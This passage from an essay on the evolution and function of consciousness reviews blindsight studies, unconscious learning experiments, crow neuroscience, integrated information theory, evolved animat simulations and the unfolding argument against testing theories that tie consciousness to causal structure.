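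If experience was there from the beginning, its existence is neither an adaptation nor a by-product of brains. But we would still need to explain how animals evolved complex experiences, such as seeing a predator while feeling hungry. Selection might have favoured brains that combined information because they made better decisions, with combined experience as a by-product. Or the combined experience might itself have helped animals decide. Tye's theory allows both possibilities, because selection could favour a brain state for guiding action whether or not the consciousness* it acquires helps it do so.

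## Experiments on what brains do without consciousness

If experience helps people do something, they should do it worse when the experience is missing. Psychologists test this by comparing how people respond to things they report being aware of and things they say they did not notice. If people can still do a task without awareness, the task does not require experience, but if they always fail, it might show what experience is for.

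Neither result is conclusive on its own. People who deny seeing anything may have had a faint experience they did not report. Whatever removed an experience may also have removed something else the task requires. And experience might improve a task without being necessary for it, as looking at the keyboard helps some people type.

In *Is Consciousness a Spandrel?*, Robinson, Maley and Piccinini used unconscious abilities to argue against strong adaptationism. The unconscious abilities of human brains are also relevant to weak adaptationism. We can learn little from a chess computer about what evolved brains need, but if a human brain can do a task without experience, at least one evolved brain does not need experience for it.

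Experiments are necessary because intuition is an unreliable guide to what requires consciousness. Michel (2026), in *Consciousness doesn't do that*, gives the example of remembering the angle of a line. People who report having no mental imagery do this as well as everyone else, even though it seems to require picturing the line. Introspection also leads people to overestimate what experience does. Someone who decides against ordering a hamburger notices the decision, but would never notice an unconscious process that kept the idea of a hamburger from coming to mind.

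### Blindsight

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see, which psychologists call blindsight. The best-studied patient, known as GY, lost almost all of this area in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. He reports having no vision on his right side, and as a boy he walked into lamp-posts. Yet in some conditions, when experimenters ask him to guess which way something on that side is moving, he is right almost every time. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O on his blind side. Most researchers conclude that people can deliberately distinguish between things they do not experience.

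Phillips argues instead, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, that blindsight patients have very poor conscious vision and are too cautious to report it. His explanation uses signal detection theory, which treats perception as a noisy signal and a report as a decision about whether the signal is strong enough.

Suppose the signal in a patient's visual system averages 0 when the screen is blank and 1.5 when it shows a spot, with random variation (standard deviation 1) in both cases. If the patient says "I saw it" only when the signal exceeds 3.5, they will report about 2 per cent of the spots. If an experimenter instead asks which of two periods contained the spot, the patient only has to pick the one with the stronger signal, and will be right about 86 per cent of the time. A patient can therefore appear almost completely blind on one test and do very well on the other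 with the same signal.

This shows only that caution could produce the pattern. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) looked for direct evidence in GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right part of her visual field. They showed her a triangle, a circle or a square and asked whether she had seen it and which shape it was. In the blind area, she reported seeing 7 of 33 shapes and correctly identified 6 of those. She also correctly identified 12 of the 26 she said she had not seen. When she could choose between "not seen", "weak glimpse", "almost clear image" and "clear image", she identified shapes more accurately the more clearly she reported seeing them, as she did in the intact part of her visual field.

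GR is only one patient, and the evidence that she had blindsight is weak. Guessing among three shapes would give about 9 correct answers out of 26, and would give 12 or more about one time in eight. The study is better evidence that a yes-or-no question can miss faint experiences. The same problem arises in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, where one patient reported none of the stimuli in his blind area. When the researchers noticed that his eyes had responded and interviewed him, he described occasional feelings of movement or vibration, which he thought were random and unrelated to the stimuli.

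Michel and Lau reply to Phillips in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* They accept that some patients have some experience in their blind areas, but argue that a vague sense that something happened cannot explain how a patient tells an X from an O. They mention a patient who reported awareness on more than half of the trials while doing no better than chance on four of five tasks. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), who tested this patient, concluded in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* that different measures of awareness give different results.

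Michel and Lau's main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment on GY, in which Navindra Persaud and colleagues showed weaker stimuli on his good side so that he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43 per cent of trials on the good side and only 3 per cent on the blind side. He bet money on his answers equally often on both sides, so general caution does not explain the difference. On the blind side, however, whether he bet was a poorer guide to whether he was right. He seemed to know that he was doing well overall, but not which of his answers were right.

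Phillips suggests that GY might apply a stricter standard on his blind side because what he experiences there hardly seems visual. Michel and Lau reply that people with normal vision are not very good at using different standards for different places. They also doubt that a strict standard in signal detection always reflects what people are willing to say. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet people don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. A signal may have to reach a certain strength before it produces any experience. If so, a patient whose signals usually fall below this level really does experience nothing.

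*Better methods won't achieve consensus* points out that researchers must agree on how experience relates to the strength of the signal and to the standard a person applies before better questionnaires can settle this. If Phillips is right, blindsight gives no reason to think that brains can discriminate without experience. On Michel and Lau's view, experience is unnecessary for some simple discriminations, though it may still matter for using vision without being asked to guess. They know of no evidence that patients use information from their blind areas in everyday life.

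In *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision*, Bhatla, Cheong and colleagues (2026) trained mice to run through a virtual environment towards a target on the left or right, and to choose a central target only if there was nothing on either side. After the experimenters removed the left primary visual cortex, 14 of 16 mice mostly ignored targets on the right and ran to the centre. Eight of those 14 did significantly better at finding the target on the right when there was no central target.

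The removal might just have made the targets on the right look fainter. To test this, the experimenters dimmed those targets for intact mice until they too ran to the centre. Without a central target, these mice ran right no more often with a dim target there than with none, so faintness alone did not reproduce the pattern. Temporarily suppressing the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, did produce a similar pattern. Bhatla and colleagues call the lost vision "putatively" conscious because they have to treat running to the centre as the mouse's report that it saw nothing.

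### Learning without awareness

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka's account of how consciousness evolved requires an animal to learn that one event predicts another after a short gap. Psychologists call the simplest version of this trace conditioning. In an influential experiment, Robert Clark and Larry Squire (1998) played people two sounds, one of which came before a puff of air to the eye. That sound was still playing when the puff arrived for some participants (delay conditioning) and stopped shortly before it for others (trace conditioning). The researchers measured whether participants learned to blink at the sound that preceded the puff, then used a questionnaire to find out whether they had noticed that it did.

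People learned equally well with the overlapping sound whether or not they had noticed the connection. With a gap, only those who had noticed it learned. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus learned with the overlap but not with the gap. The samples were very small, with three to eight people per group in the graphs that Northwestern University reproduces from the study. According to *Fishnition*, several researchers still used the result to argue that honeybees and fruit flies are conscious, because these insects can learn across a gap.

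That argument relies on an ambiguity in the word "aware". Everyone in the experiment could hear the sounds and feel the puffs, but the unaware participants did not know that a particular sound came before the puff. The result is evidence that trace conditioning in people goes with knowledge they can report, which is a form of access. It does not show whether someone could learn the connection without experiencing the sound or the puff at all.

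Later experiments also cast doubt on the contrast between the two procedures. *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* reports two experiments using the same method, in which only people who noticed the connection learned, whether or not there was a gap. *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, a preregistered experiment from 2026, found no learning in the behaviour or electrical brain activity of people who had not noticed the connection. If awareness matters for both procedures, trace conditioning is not a special sign of awareness.

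Other evidence suggests that learning can happen without any awareness. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011), in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, discuss trace conditioning in patients diagnosed as vegetative, although such a diagnosis does not prove that a patient has no experience. *Rapid Amygdala Responses during Trace Fear Conditioning without Awareness* describes an experiment in which people saw faces hidden by other images and received electric shocks after some of the faces. When the participants first saw the faces again, neither their expectations of a shock nor their sweating distinguished the faces that had come before shocks from the others. The case for unconscious learning in this experiment depends on less direct measures, such as brain responses.

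*What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* gives clearer examples for the simplest kinds of associative learning. Cats without a midbrain or forebrain learned that one tone came before a shock and another did not, and slowly learned the reverse when the experimenters swapped the tones. The isolated spinal cords of mammals can also learn to associate a cue with the shock that follows it. If experience depends on the forebrain or upper brainstem, as most theories hold, this learning can happen without experience.

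In instrumental conditioning, an animal learns which of its actions lead to a reward. Lina Skora and colleagues (2021) found that people could not do this with cues hidden from their awareness, and concluded that such learning requires awareness. But as Michel points out, rats can learn this way using a spinal cord surgically disconnected from the brain, and so can headless cockroaches. Monkeys with blindsight have also learned to look towards a hidden area, using a cue in their blind field that signalled when they had found it. They were apparently unaware of the cue, because they kept searching after they had found the area.

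Unless severed spinal cords are conscious, these results show that some instrumental learning does not require conscious experience. They do not show that people can learn everything about rewards unconsciously. Even if a spinal cord can learn to hold a leg in one position, learning to choose between unfamiliar symbols might still depend on conscious experience.

### Hidden sentences and sums

In 2012, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people could read short sentences and do arithmetic without awareness. They used a technique called continuous flash suppression, in which a rapidly changing pattern shown to one eye can keep people from noticing, for a second or more, an image shown to the other. People became aware of hidden phrases that made little sense, such as "I ironed coffee", sooner than sensible ones. After a hidden sum such as 9 − 3 − 4, they were quicker to say the answer,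 2, when it appeared on the screen. This happened with subtraction but not addition.

The evidence that people can combine the meanings of words or follow several steps in a calculation without consciousness has not held up well. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018 and found a generally weak effect, with no support for the claim that it occurred for subtraction but not addition. They judged the evidence for unconscious arithmetic inconclusive. In the same year, Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues failed to reproduce the result for sentences.

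Problems with how experimenters measure awareness have weakened other claims too. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) cites several reports of unconscious perception that other researchers could not reproduce once they let people describe partial awareness. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports five studies in which people who said they had not noticed an unexpected object could still say something about its location, colour and shape. As a group, they also tended to under-report what they had noticed.

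Experiments can also miss unconscious perception that does occur. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many procedures set too strict a standard for classifying perception as unconscious. If experimenters exclude everyone who can do the task at all, assuming they must have seen something, unconscious perception will seem not to exist. The experiments on reading and arithmetic therefore do not show that such processing requires awareness, but at present they are not good evidence that complicated thought can occur without experience.

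### When awareness and ability fail together

The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield described people who carried on with familiar activities during epileptic seizures. One patient kept playing the piano, another kept walking home, and a third kept driving but might later find that he had gone through red lights. Neurologists used to call these complex partial seizures. Patients in this state can follow habits but seem unable to plan or to respond to anything unusual. The philosopher John Searle took this as evidence that consciousness makes behaviour flexible and creative.

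However, a seizure disrupts many brain processes at once. It could remove experience and, separately, stop a person from planning by interfering with memory, attention or the control of action. Block objected that these patients seem to lose access consciousness, which could by itself explain their inflexibility. They may also feel something during a seizure and not remember it afterwards.

More recently, Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel have proposed that conscious perception evolved to support planning that uses an internal model of the world. Krakauer and Quilty-Dunn, in *Perceptual consciousness probably did not evolve for model-based planning*, reply that the planning in this proposal is itself unconscious, and that unconscious model-based planning probably does not exist. Herzog and Doerig, in *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, object that the functions Fleming and Michel describe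 do not require consciousness. We cannot use the seizures to choose between these views, because the seizures do not remove experience while leaving the machinery for planning intact.

Experiments on healthy people have a less obvious version of the same problem. Researchers usually make a stimulus unconscious by showing it very briefly, covering it with another image or distracting the participant. These methods also make it harder for the brain to tell one stimulus from another. Michel uses the term "signal strength" for how well a person can tell stimuli apart. It depends on the perceiver as well as the stimulus, so putting on glasses increases the signal strength of a distant sign without changing the sign.

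Hard tasks need stronger signals than easy ones. Suppose an easy task needs a signal strength of 1 and a hard task needs 2. A clearly visible picture provides 3 and a masked one 1.5. People can then do both tasks with the visible picture but only the easy one with the masked picture, even if conscious experience contributes nothing to either. An experimenter who overlooks signal strength will conclude that the hard task requires consciousness.

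Michel explains much of the research on learning this way. In a follow-up study, *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*, Clark and Squire found that distracted people fail to learn across a gap even when the experimenter has already told them the connection. Distraction weakens the signal from the sound, and learning across a gap is harder than learning with an overlap. Similarly, the techniques that hid Skora's cues may have left too little signal to learn from, whereas blindsight leaves monkeys with a stronger one. This is a good explanation of why hidden cues don't produce learning but cues shown to monkeys with blindsight do, provided the monkeys really did not experience them.

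### Matching performance while awareness differs

Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham tried to remove this confound in 2006. They showed people a shape followed by a second image that partly masked it, and varied the interval between them. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, they report two intervals at which people identified the shape equally well but more often said they had seen it at one than at the other. If signal strength was the same in both conditions, any remaining difference in brain activity should be due to awareness. Brain scans showed more activity in part of the prefrontal cortex when people reported more awareness.

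The result depends on whether the two conditions matched. In *Absolute and relative blindsight*, Balsdon and Azzopardi repeated the experiment and found that the difference disappeared when they measured performance with a task that response bias cannot affect. In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) argue that people used different standards for saying "seen" at the two intervals. If so, the original experiment does not separate experience from performance, though the method could still work with better measures.

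Persaud's experiment on GY used the same principle, and GY bet less accurately on his blind side. In another experiment, Persaud and Alan Cowey asked him to say where a stimulus had *not* appeared. On his blind side he did worse than chance, because he kept choosing the place where it had appeared. He did even worse when the stimulus was stronger. This is hard to explain by a weak signal, since a stronger signal should help. Michel suggests that experience may be connected with judging one's own accuracy, as in the betting task, and with overriding an automatic response to follow a new rule.

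These are more promising candidates than most because the experiments were at least designed to rule out the obvious alternative explanation. But the evidence comes from one man with brain damage, which may have separately disrupted the pathways needed for control and self-assessment. It would be much stronger if healthy people showed the same pattern when they performed equally well on two sets of stimuli but were more aware of one set than the other.

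Schwitzgebel's *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* raises a deeper objection to matching. Suppose researchers want to know whether being tall helps basketball players, but they compare only players with equally long bones. They will miss most of the effect, because long bones are a large part of what makes people tall. Michel and Lau reply to this kind of objection that signal strength and awareness do not always go together, as in blindsight. Schwitzgebel answers that the same is true of height and bone length, since people are a centimetre or two taller in the morning than at night because the tissue between their bones compresses during the day.

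According to workspace theory, being conscious of something partly consists in being able to use it for many purposes, including telling it apart from other things. If so, experimenters who match people's ability to tell things apart might remove part of the consciousness they want to study. Schwitzgebel argues, without claiming that workspace theory is true, that experimenters cannot decide whether to control for performance without some view of what consciousness is. A difference found without matching may be due to signal strength, but matching may hide something that consciousness does.

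### What reports can show

All these studies judge whether a person had an experience by what the person says, which button they press or how they bet. People can do these things only if they have access to the information, meaning that it is available for controlling action. The studies therefore compare the presence and absence of access more directly than the presence and absence of experience. If people who report nothing cannot follow a new rule, following the rule might need experience. Alternatively, reporting and following the rule might both need access, and experience might contribute to neither.

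Some researchers avoid asking for reports by showing people clearly visible images without giving them a task. They infer what the people experienced from earlier trials or from signs such as eye movements. Cabral-Calderin and colleagues note that activity at the front of the brain is often weaker in such experiments, which suggests that some of it reflects the task of reporting. This method helps researchers find out which activity accompanies experience, but it is less helpful for finding what experience does, because removing the task also removes the behaviour that experience might have improved. Researchers also still need people's reports to check that the indirect signs are reliable.

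In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published the largest direct test of workspace theory against integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how far a system's causal structure exceeds that of its separate parts. The consortium included supporters of both theories, who agreed on predictions in advance. It recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds.

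Workspace theory and integrated information theory each had some successes and some important failures. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it disappeared. The researchers mostly did not find the second. The prefrontal cortex also carried information about whether someone was seeing, say, a face or an object, but little about some other features they could plainly see. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the image was visible. Activity there lasted that long, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchronisation.

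The experiment was not designed to show what experience does. People could see all the images clearly, so it did not compare doing something with and without experience. Even if the results had fully supported workspace theory, the evolutionary question would have remained open because, as Mikhalevich points out, the theory fits both adaptation and by-product. If the results had supported integrated information theory, biologists would still have needed to find out whether selection favoured integration for its effects, and whether experience added anything to those effects.

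### Crows and other distant relatives

Animals cannot speak, but some can learn to report what they detect. Andreas Nieder and colleagues (2020) trained two crows to report whether a faint shape had appeared on a screen. After a delay, a coloured signal showed the crow which response meant "yes" on that trial, so the crow could not prepare its movement while it waited. The researchers recorded the activity of individual cells in a brain area called the nidopallium caudolaterale during the task.

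In the crows studied by Nieder and colleagues, the cells' activity at first mostly reflected how bright the shape was, but later in the trial it predicted what the crow would report. When the shape was so faint that the crow reported it only some of the time, this later activity differed depending on whether the crow reported it, although the image was the same. Nieder and colleagues described the activity as a neural correlate of sensory consciousness. Recordings from monkeys show a similar pattern.

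The delay makes it unlikely that the cells were just preparing a movement, but they might have been storing an unconscious decision about whether the shape had appeared. The experiment is good evidence that crows have access, meaning that they can hold information ready for flexible use. Whether they also experienced the shape depends on how access relates to experience, as it does in people.

The results are especially interesting because birds do not have a layered cortex like that of mammals. According to Mikhalevich, early neurobiologists saw brain evolution as a series of stages leading up to the human brain, which long led researchers to underestimate birds. Researchers now think the nidopallium caudolaterale functions much like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, although the two areas evolved separately. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago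 and may already have been conscious. If so, crows and humans could have inherited consciousness from it but evolved separate ways to use it.

Octopuses and bees are better candidates for a separate origin, since their lineages split from ours much earlier. If experience evolved at least three times, as Ginsburg and Jablonka's account suggests, this would count against the view that it is an accident, but the number of origins matters less than which lineages they occurred in. Evolution has produced so many lineages that a rare accident could easily happen three times. It would be more surprising if all three happened in lineages with complex brains. If one lineage in twenty has such a brain and accidents occur at random, the chance of this is one in 8,000.

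If experience evolved more than once, we could not tell from that whether selection favoured experience or only the kind of brain that produces it. Experience could well evolve repeatedly as an adaptation, as wings did, if it helped active animals learn or make decisions. But a necessary by-product would also appear each time selection produced the trait it accompanies. For example, birds and mammals evolved four-chambered hearts separately, and in both groups the beating heart makes a sound.

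Comparing lineages can sometimes show that a by-product is avoidable. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but octopus eyes lack the vertebrate blind spot because their nerve fibres leave from behind the retina. The equivalent for consciousness would be finding an animal that processes information much as we do but has no experience. Biologists could then test whether it was worse at anything.

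To recognise such an animal, biologists would need a way to tell which animals are conscious, a difficulty Mikhalevich calls the measurement problem. This problem also weakens the argument against consciousness being an accident. People attribute experience to octopuses and not to clams largely because octopuses learn and behave flexibly. Researchers who use complex abilities to identify conscious animals will inevitably find that conscious animals have complex abilities.

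Researchers trying to work out which animals are conscious can start by assuming a theory, but their choice of theory may settle the answer before they study the animals. A theory that requires language rules out octopuses, for example, and integrated information theory may imply that many untested systems are conscious. Researchers can instead look for signs of consciousness without assuming a theory, but then they have little reason to trust the signs. Birch proposes a compromise in which researchers assume only that certain abilities probably contribute to experience, and revise the list as they learn more. Kristin Andrews similarly suggests starting with the signs that convince us in familiar animals and using them to find other signs.

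Seth compares this with the history of measuring temperature. Scientists began with crude thermometers and poor theories of heat, then used each to improve the other. The comparison is encouraging, but those scientists could check a thermometer against many things they knew to be hot or cold. Only humans can describe their experiences, and nobody knows how far the signs of consciousness that work in humans apply to an octopus.

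Mikhalevich adds that evolutionary theory has to be part of this process, but that relying on it is also circular. If biologists knew what consciousness evolved to do, they could look for it in lineages that had faced the same selection pressures. But to find out what it evolved to do, they need to compare conscious and unconscious animals, which requires reliable signs of consciousness.

Moshe Shay Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021) looked for a task in which conscious and unconscious perception have opposite effects. They showed people and rhesus monkeys a cue on one side of a screen before a target appeared on the other. When the cue lasted 250 milliseconds, people could see it, and they learned to look the other way and found the target faster. When it lasted 33 milliseconds, they reported not seeing it, and it slowed them down by drawing their attention to the wrong side. The monkeys showed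 the same pattern, which Ben-Haim and colleagues took as evidence that monkeys also have both conscious and unconscious perception.

Michel objects that the shorter cue also gave a much weaker signal, which might have been enough to attract attention but not enough to learn the rule. He suggests strengthening the cue while keeping it unconscious. If the monkeys then did even worse, as GY did on his blind side, a weak signal could not explain their failure. That would make it more likely that following the rule depends on consciousness in monkeys as well as people, though it would not show whether the experience itself or only access was responsible.

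## Which feature of brains consciousness would be a by-product of

Anyone who calls consciousness a by-product of the brain has to say which feature of the brain it accompanies. Robinson, Maley and Piccinini suggest powerful information processing, which is a feature of the computation a brain performs, or tightly connected processing units, which are a feature of the physical causal structure that performs it. Other authors think the relevant feature is the living tissue.

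Suppose engineers recorded every neuron and connection in a woman's brain and ran a perfect simulation of it on an ordinary computer. If consciousness is a by-product of the brain's computation, the simulation is conscious. If it is a by-product of the brain's physical causal structure, the simulation probably is not conscious, because the computer's circuits are not connected the way her neurons are. To make a conscious copy, the engineers would have to build a machine with a separate physical part for each neuron. If consciousness is a by-product of living tissue, even that machine would not be conscious.

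### The computation

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* argues against this view but explains its appeal. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on what a system does, including how its internal states affect one another, and not on what it is made of. Computational functionalists add that the relevant activity is computation, which in Turing's sense means applying a finite set of rules to symbols. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that circuits of very simplified neurons can carry out logical operations. For example, a cell that fires only when two others both fire computes "and". This encouraged the idea that a brain is a kind of computer.

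If this view is right, anything that runs the same computation as a conscious brain is also conscious, whether it came about through evolution, training or engineering. Our ancestors therefore could not have competed with unconscious rivals that ran the same computation. The competent zombies that Dawkins wondered about would have to achieve the same results without running that computation.

A brain can usually get the same result in more than one way. A child can work out 7 × 8 by adding up seven eights or by remembering the answer from a table. If experience came with adding but not with remembering, only a brain that added would be conscious, even if both methods gave the same answers. Natural selection would favour one method over the other only for reasons such as speed, accuracy or the resources needed. A table of the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers needs 810,000 entries,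 so selection might well favour adding. Experience would then have spread because it came with the method that needed less memory.

Computational functionalists therefore have to say which computation matters, and whether experience is identical to it or only accompanies it. If the two are identical and selection favoured the computation, then selection also favoured experience.

### Integrated information

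The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on physical causal structure. In *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, Tononi and Koch (2014) begin with features that they think every experience has, then ask what a physical system would need to have them. One of these features is unity. Someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has a single experience of the whole word, rather than separate experiences of "HONEY" and "MOON". Tononi and Koch infer that the physical basis of an experience must also be more than a collection of independent parts. Integrated information, or Φ, measures the degree to which a system is more than its parts.

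A loop of two units, A and B, illustrates the idea. Each unit can be on or off, and at every step each takes on the state the other just had. If the pair's four possible states are equally likely, its present state carries 2 bits of information about its next state, because it determines that state completely. But A's present state carries no information about A's next state, which depends only on B, and the same is true of B. The units carry 0 bits separately and 2 bits together, so Φ is 2 bits.

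If each unit copied its own previous state instead, the pair would still carry 2 bits, but each unit would carry 1 bit by itself. The pair would carry no more than its units do separately, so Φ would be 0. A system of more than two units can be divided in many ways, and researchers measure Φ across the division that leaves the parts most nearly independent. A system of two unconnected halves therefore has a Φ of 0.

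Tononi and his colleagues later changed the measure. In the newer version, researchers disrupt the connections between two parts in one direction only, choosing the disruption that does the least damage. Disrupting either connection in the loop changes what the pair does. But if B copies A, and A responds only to random input from outside, there is no connection from B to A to disrupt, so Φ is 0. The newer measure gives every network without loops a Φ of 0, whereas the older one gives this one-way chain 1 bit.

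According to integrated information theory, an experience is a maximally integrated causal structure, not something that the structure produces. This would explain why people who lose most of their cerebellum, which contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, move unsteadily and slur their speech but do not report any loss of consciousness. Supporters say the cerebellum's circuits work too independently of one another to form an integrated whole. Approximate measures of Φ are also low in coma and high in waking people, though the theory had mixed results in the Cogitate Consortium's experiment. A computational functionalist can reply that the cerebellum and the comatose brain do not perform the right computations.

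The theories disagree about computers. Tononi and Koch conclude that a digital computer would experience "next to nothing" even while faithfully simulating a human brain, because Φ depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another, not on what they simulate.

### Evolving integrated networks

Researchers have used simulated evolution to study why brains might have become integrated. Tononi was a co-author of the three main studies. In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simple agents that had to navigate a maze. Each agent had 12 on-off units: six sensors, four internal units and two units that controlled its movement. The maze was a series of walls, each with one door in a random place. A signal in each doorway indicated whether the next door was to the right, but it disappeared when the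 agent left the doorway, so the agent could use the signal only by storing it until the next wall.

Each of the 64 runs started with 300 random genomes. Each genome determined how an agent's units affected one another. Over 50,000 generations, agents that got further through the maze left more offspring, with random mutations. In the most successful run, the agents began to store the signal after about 15,000 generations. The best of them reached 88 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 93 per cent for a hand-designed controller.

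Agents with higher scores tended to have higher Φ. Across the 64 runs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.937, where 1 would mean that ranking the agents by score and by Φ gave the same order. *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) describes Φ as the clear winner among six measures that the researchers compared. However, the most integrated part of an agent usually consisted of sensors and movement units, and occasionally included the unit the agent used as memory. Edlund and colleagues also used an older measure of Φ, so their result does not show that selection favoured loops in particular.

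Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013), in *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, repeated the experiment with 126 runs of 60,000 generations and found a weaker correlation. Within single lineages it averaged 0.69 and varied a great deal. They also found that agents needed a higher minimum Φ to reach a higher score, but many agents had much more than the minimum and did no better. The simulation did not penalize extra complexity, whereas real animals need energy to maintain their neurons.

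Joshi and colleagues also switched selection off after 45,000 generations, when the best agents scored about 91 per cent and the highest Φ was 1.57 bits. Within 1,000 generations of random reproduction, the highest score had fallen to 0.03 per cent, and the corresponding Φ was 0.12 bits. This shows that selection had been maintaining the integration, but not that it favoured integration for its own effects. A by-product would also disappear if selection stopped maintaining the trait that produces it, as heartbeats eventually would if selection stopped maintaining hearts.

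*Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) used the newer measure and a different kind of task. Its agents had two sensors, four internal units and two movement units, and had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. The blocks also drifted sideways, so an agent had to combine what it sensed at different moments. Albantakis and colleagues ran evolution 50 times for each of four tasks, each time for 60,000 generations.

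In the easiest task, the agents had to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Only the wide blocks could activate both sensors at once, so agents could tell the sizes apart without much memory. Thirteen of the 50 lineages got a perfect score, and seven of those had a Φ of 0. One lineage lost its integration after about 13,800 generations and immediately did better.

In the hardest task, the agents had to catch blocks of widths 3 and 6 and avoid those of widths 4 and 5, which required them to remember at least three steps. All eight lineages that scored above 90 per cent had integrated networks. The best agent with an integrated network scored 97.7 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent for the best agent without one. The average correlation between Φ and score within a lineage rose from 0.11 in the easiest task to 0.50 in the hardest. Φ also rose in the easiest task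 when the researchers disabled one sensor, which forced the agents to rely more on memory.

A later study, *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats* (2020), found lower Φ in agents whose success did not depend on interacting with others. Together these results make it plausible that animals with few neurons and complicated lives would evolve integrated brains. The results are evidence about experience only if integrated information theory is true.

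### Unfolding a loop

Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a Φ of 0 could in principle solve any of these tasks if it had enough units and time, because one can "unfold" a network with loops into one without them. Suppose a looped network has 10 units and runs for 100 steps. To unfold it, an engineer makes 101 copies of the 10 units, one set for the starting state and one for each step. If unit A affects unit B in the original network, the engineer connects the copy of A in each set to the copy of B in the next set. Signals then pass only from each set to the next, so the new network has no loops.

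The unfolded network has 10 × 101 = 1,010 units. It does exactly what the original does for 100 steps, but its Φ is 0. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that every looped network has a loop-free equivalent for any chosen length of time. In one example, a small looped network has a Φ of 0.28 bits, while a loop-free chain with the same input and output has a Φ of 0.

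If the 86 billion neurons of a human brain updated a thousand times a second, unfolding one minute of activity would take about 60,000 copies of the brain, or 5 million billion neurons. A brain with loops needs far fewer because the same neurons can do one job after another.

If integrated information theory is true, consciousness may be a by-product of selection for brains that use fewer neurons. Animals needed to remember, compare and decide, but they lacked the space and food to support a new set of neurons for every moment. Selection therefore favoured brains that reused their neurons, which requires loops. According to the theory, these loops made the brains integrated and therefore conscious. An animal with unlimited space and food could have behaved in the same way without any experience.

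In the 2015 version of their essay, Tononi and Koch instead argue that consciousness is adaptive, because an integrated brain can perform more functions with the same number of neurons and connections. They also say that their theory takes no position on the function of experience as such, just as physicists do not ask what mass is for. But if integration saves neurons, and experience is integration, then selection favoured experience. This is a form of weak adaptationism, which allows that an animal with unlimited neurons could do without experience.

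This reply works only if integration itself, and not just the reuse of units, saves neurons. In the easiest block task, seven lineages reached a perfect score with units that fed back only into themselves. These agents reused units to store information, but their Φ was 0 because a single unit has no parts to integrate. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) describes how to replace a conscious system with one that behaves identically, has a Φ of 0 and is no larger. Economy therefore does not always require integration. But in the hardest task, the best agents had combinations of units that did things no single unit did, and integration itself does seem to have been useful there. The reply is therefore reasonable for complicated brains.

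On this account, selection favoured experience because it saves neurons, not because pain makes an animal careful or hunger makes it look for food. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* goes further and denies that experience is merely "along for the ride". It argues that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so people, not their neurons, cause their deliberate actions. But this claim does not identify anything a conscious animal does that its unfolded twin would not do.

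### Whether experiments could test the theory

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, think that unfolding is fatal to integrated information theory and to any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report, or against other measurements that they have checked against reports.
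2. For any network with loops, there is a network without loops that gives the same outputs, including the same reports.
3. No experiment that relies on such outputs can therefore tell the two networks apart.
4. According to integrated information theory, one of these networks is conscious and the other is not.
5. The theory is therefore either false or impossible to test.

The theory is false if the unfolded network is conscious. Doerig and colleagues say that supporters who insist the network is unconscious have no reason to think so except that they already believe the theory. Stimulating the brain directly would not help, since that only adds another kind of input.

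One reply is that scientists can look inside the networks as well as at their inputs and outputs. He and colleagues calculate that in their example, recording from a single internal unit would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units would do so after about four. But this would show only which network has the loops. A scientist would still need an independent reason to think that the loops affect experience.

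Supporters could look for that reason in human brains, where experience and causal structure change together, and then apply the theory to other systems, as scientists normally do with cases they can't check. But what a brain can do also changes between waking and coma. Evidence from people could show that integration is a reliable sign of consciousness in brains like ours, but could not easily show whether an unfolded brain would be conscious, because nobody has one to examine and its reports would be the same either way.

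*When philosophical nuance matters* criticizes Doerig and colleagues on different grounds, pointing out that theories of this kind do not require neurons, since any material with the right network structure would do. These theories may therefore be compatible with functionalism, provided that what a system "does" includes how its parts affect one another. The disagreement is then partly about how much internal detail matters. On one extreme view, only a system's outputs matter, so the unfolded network is as conscious as the original.

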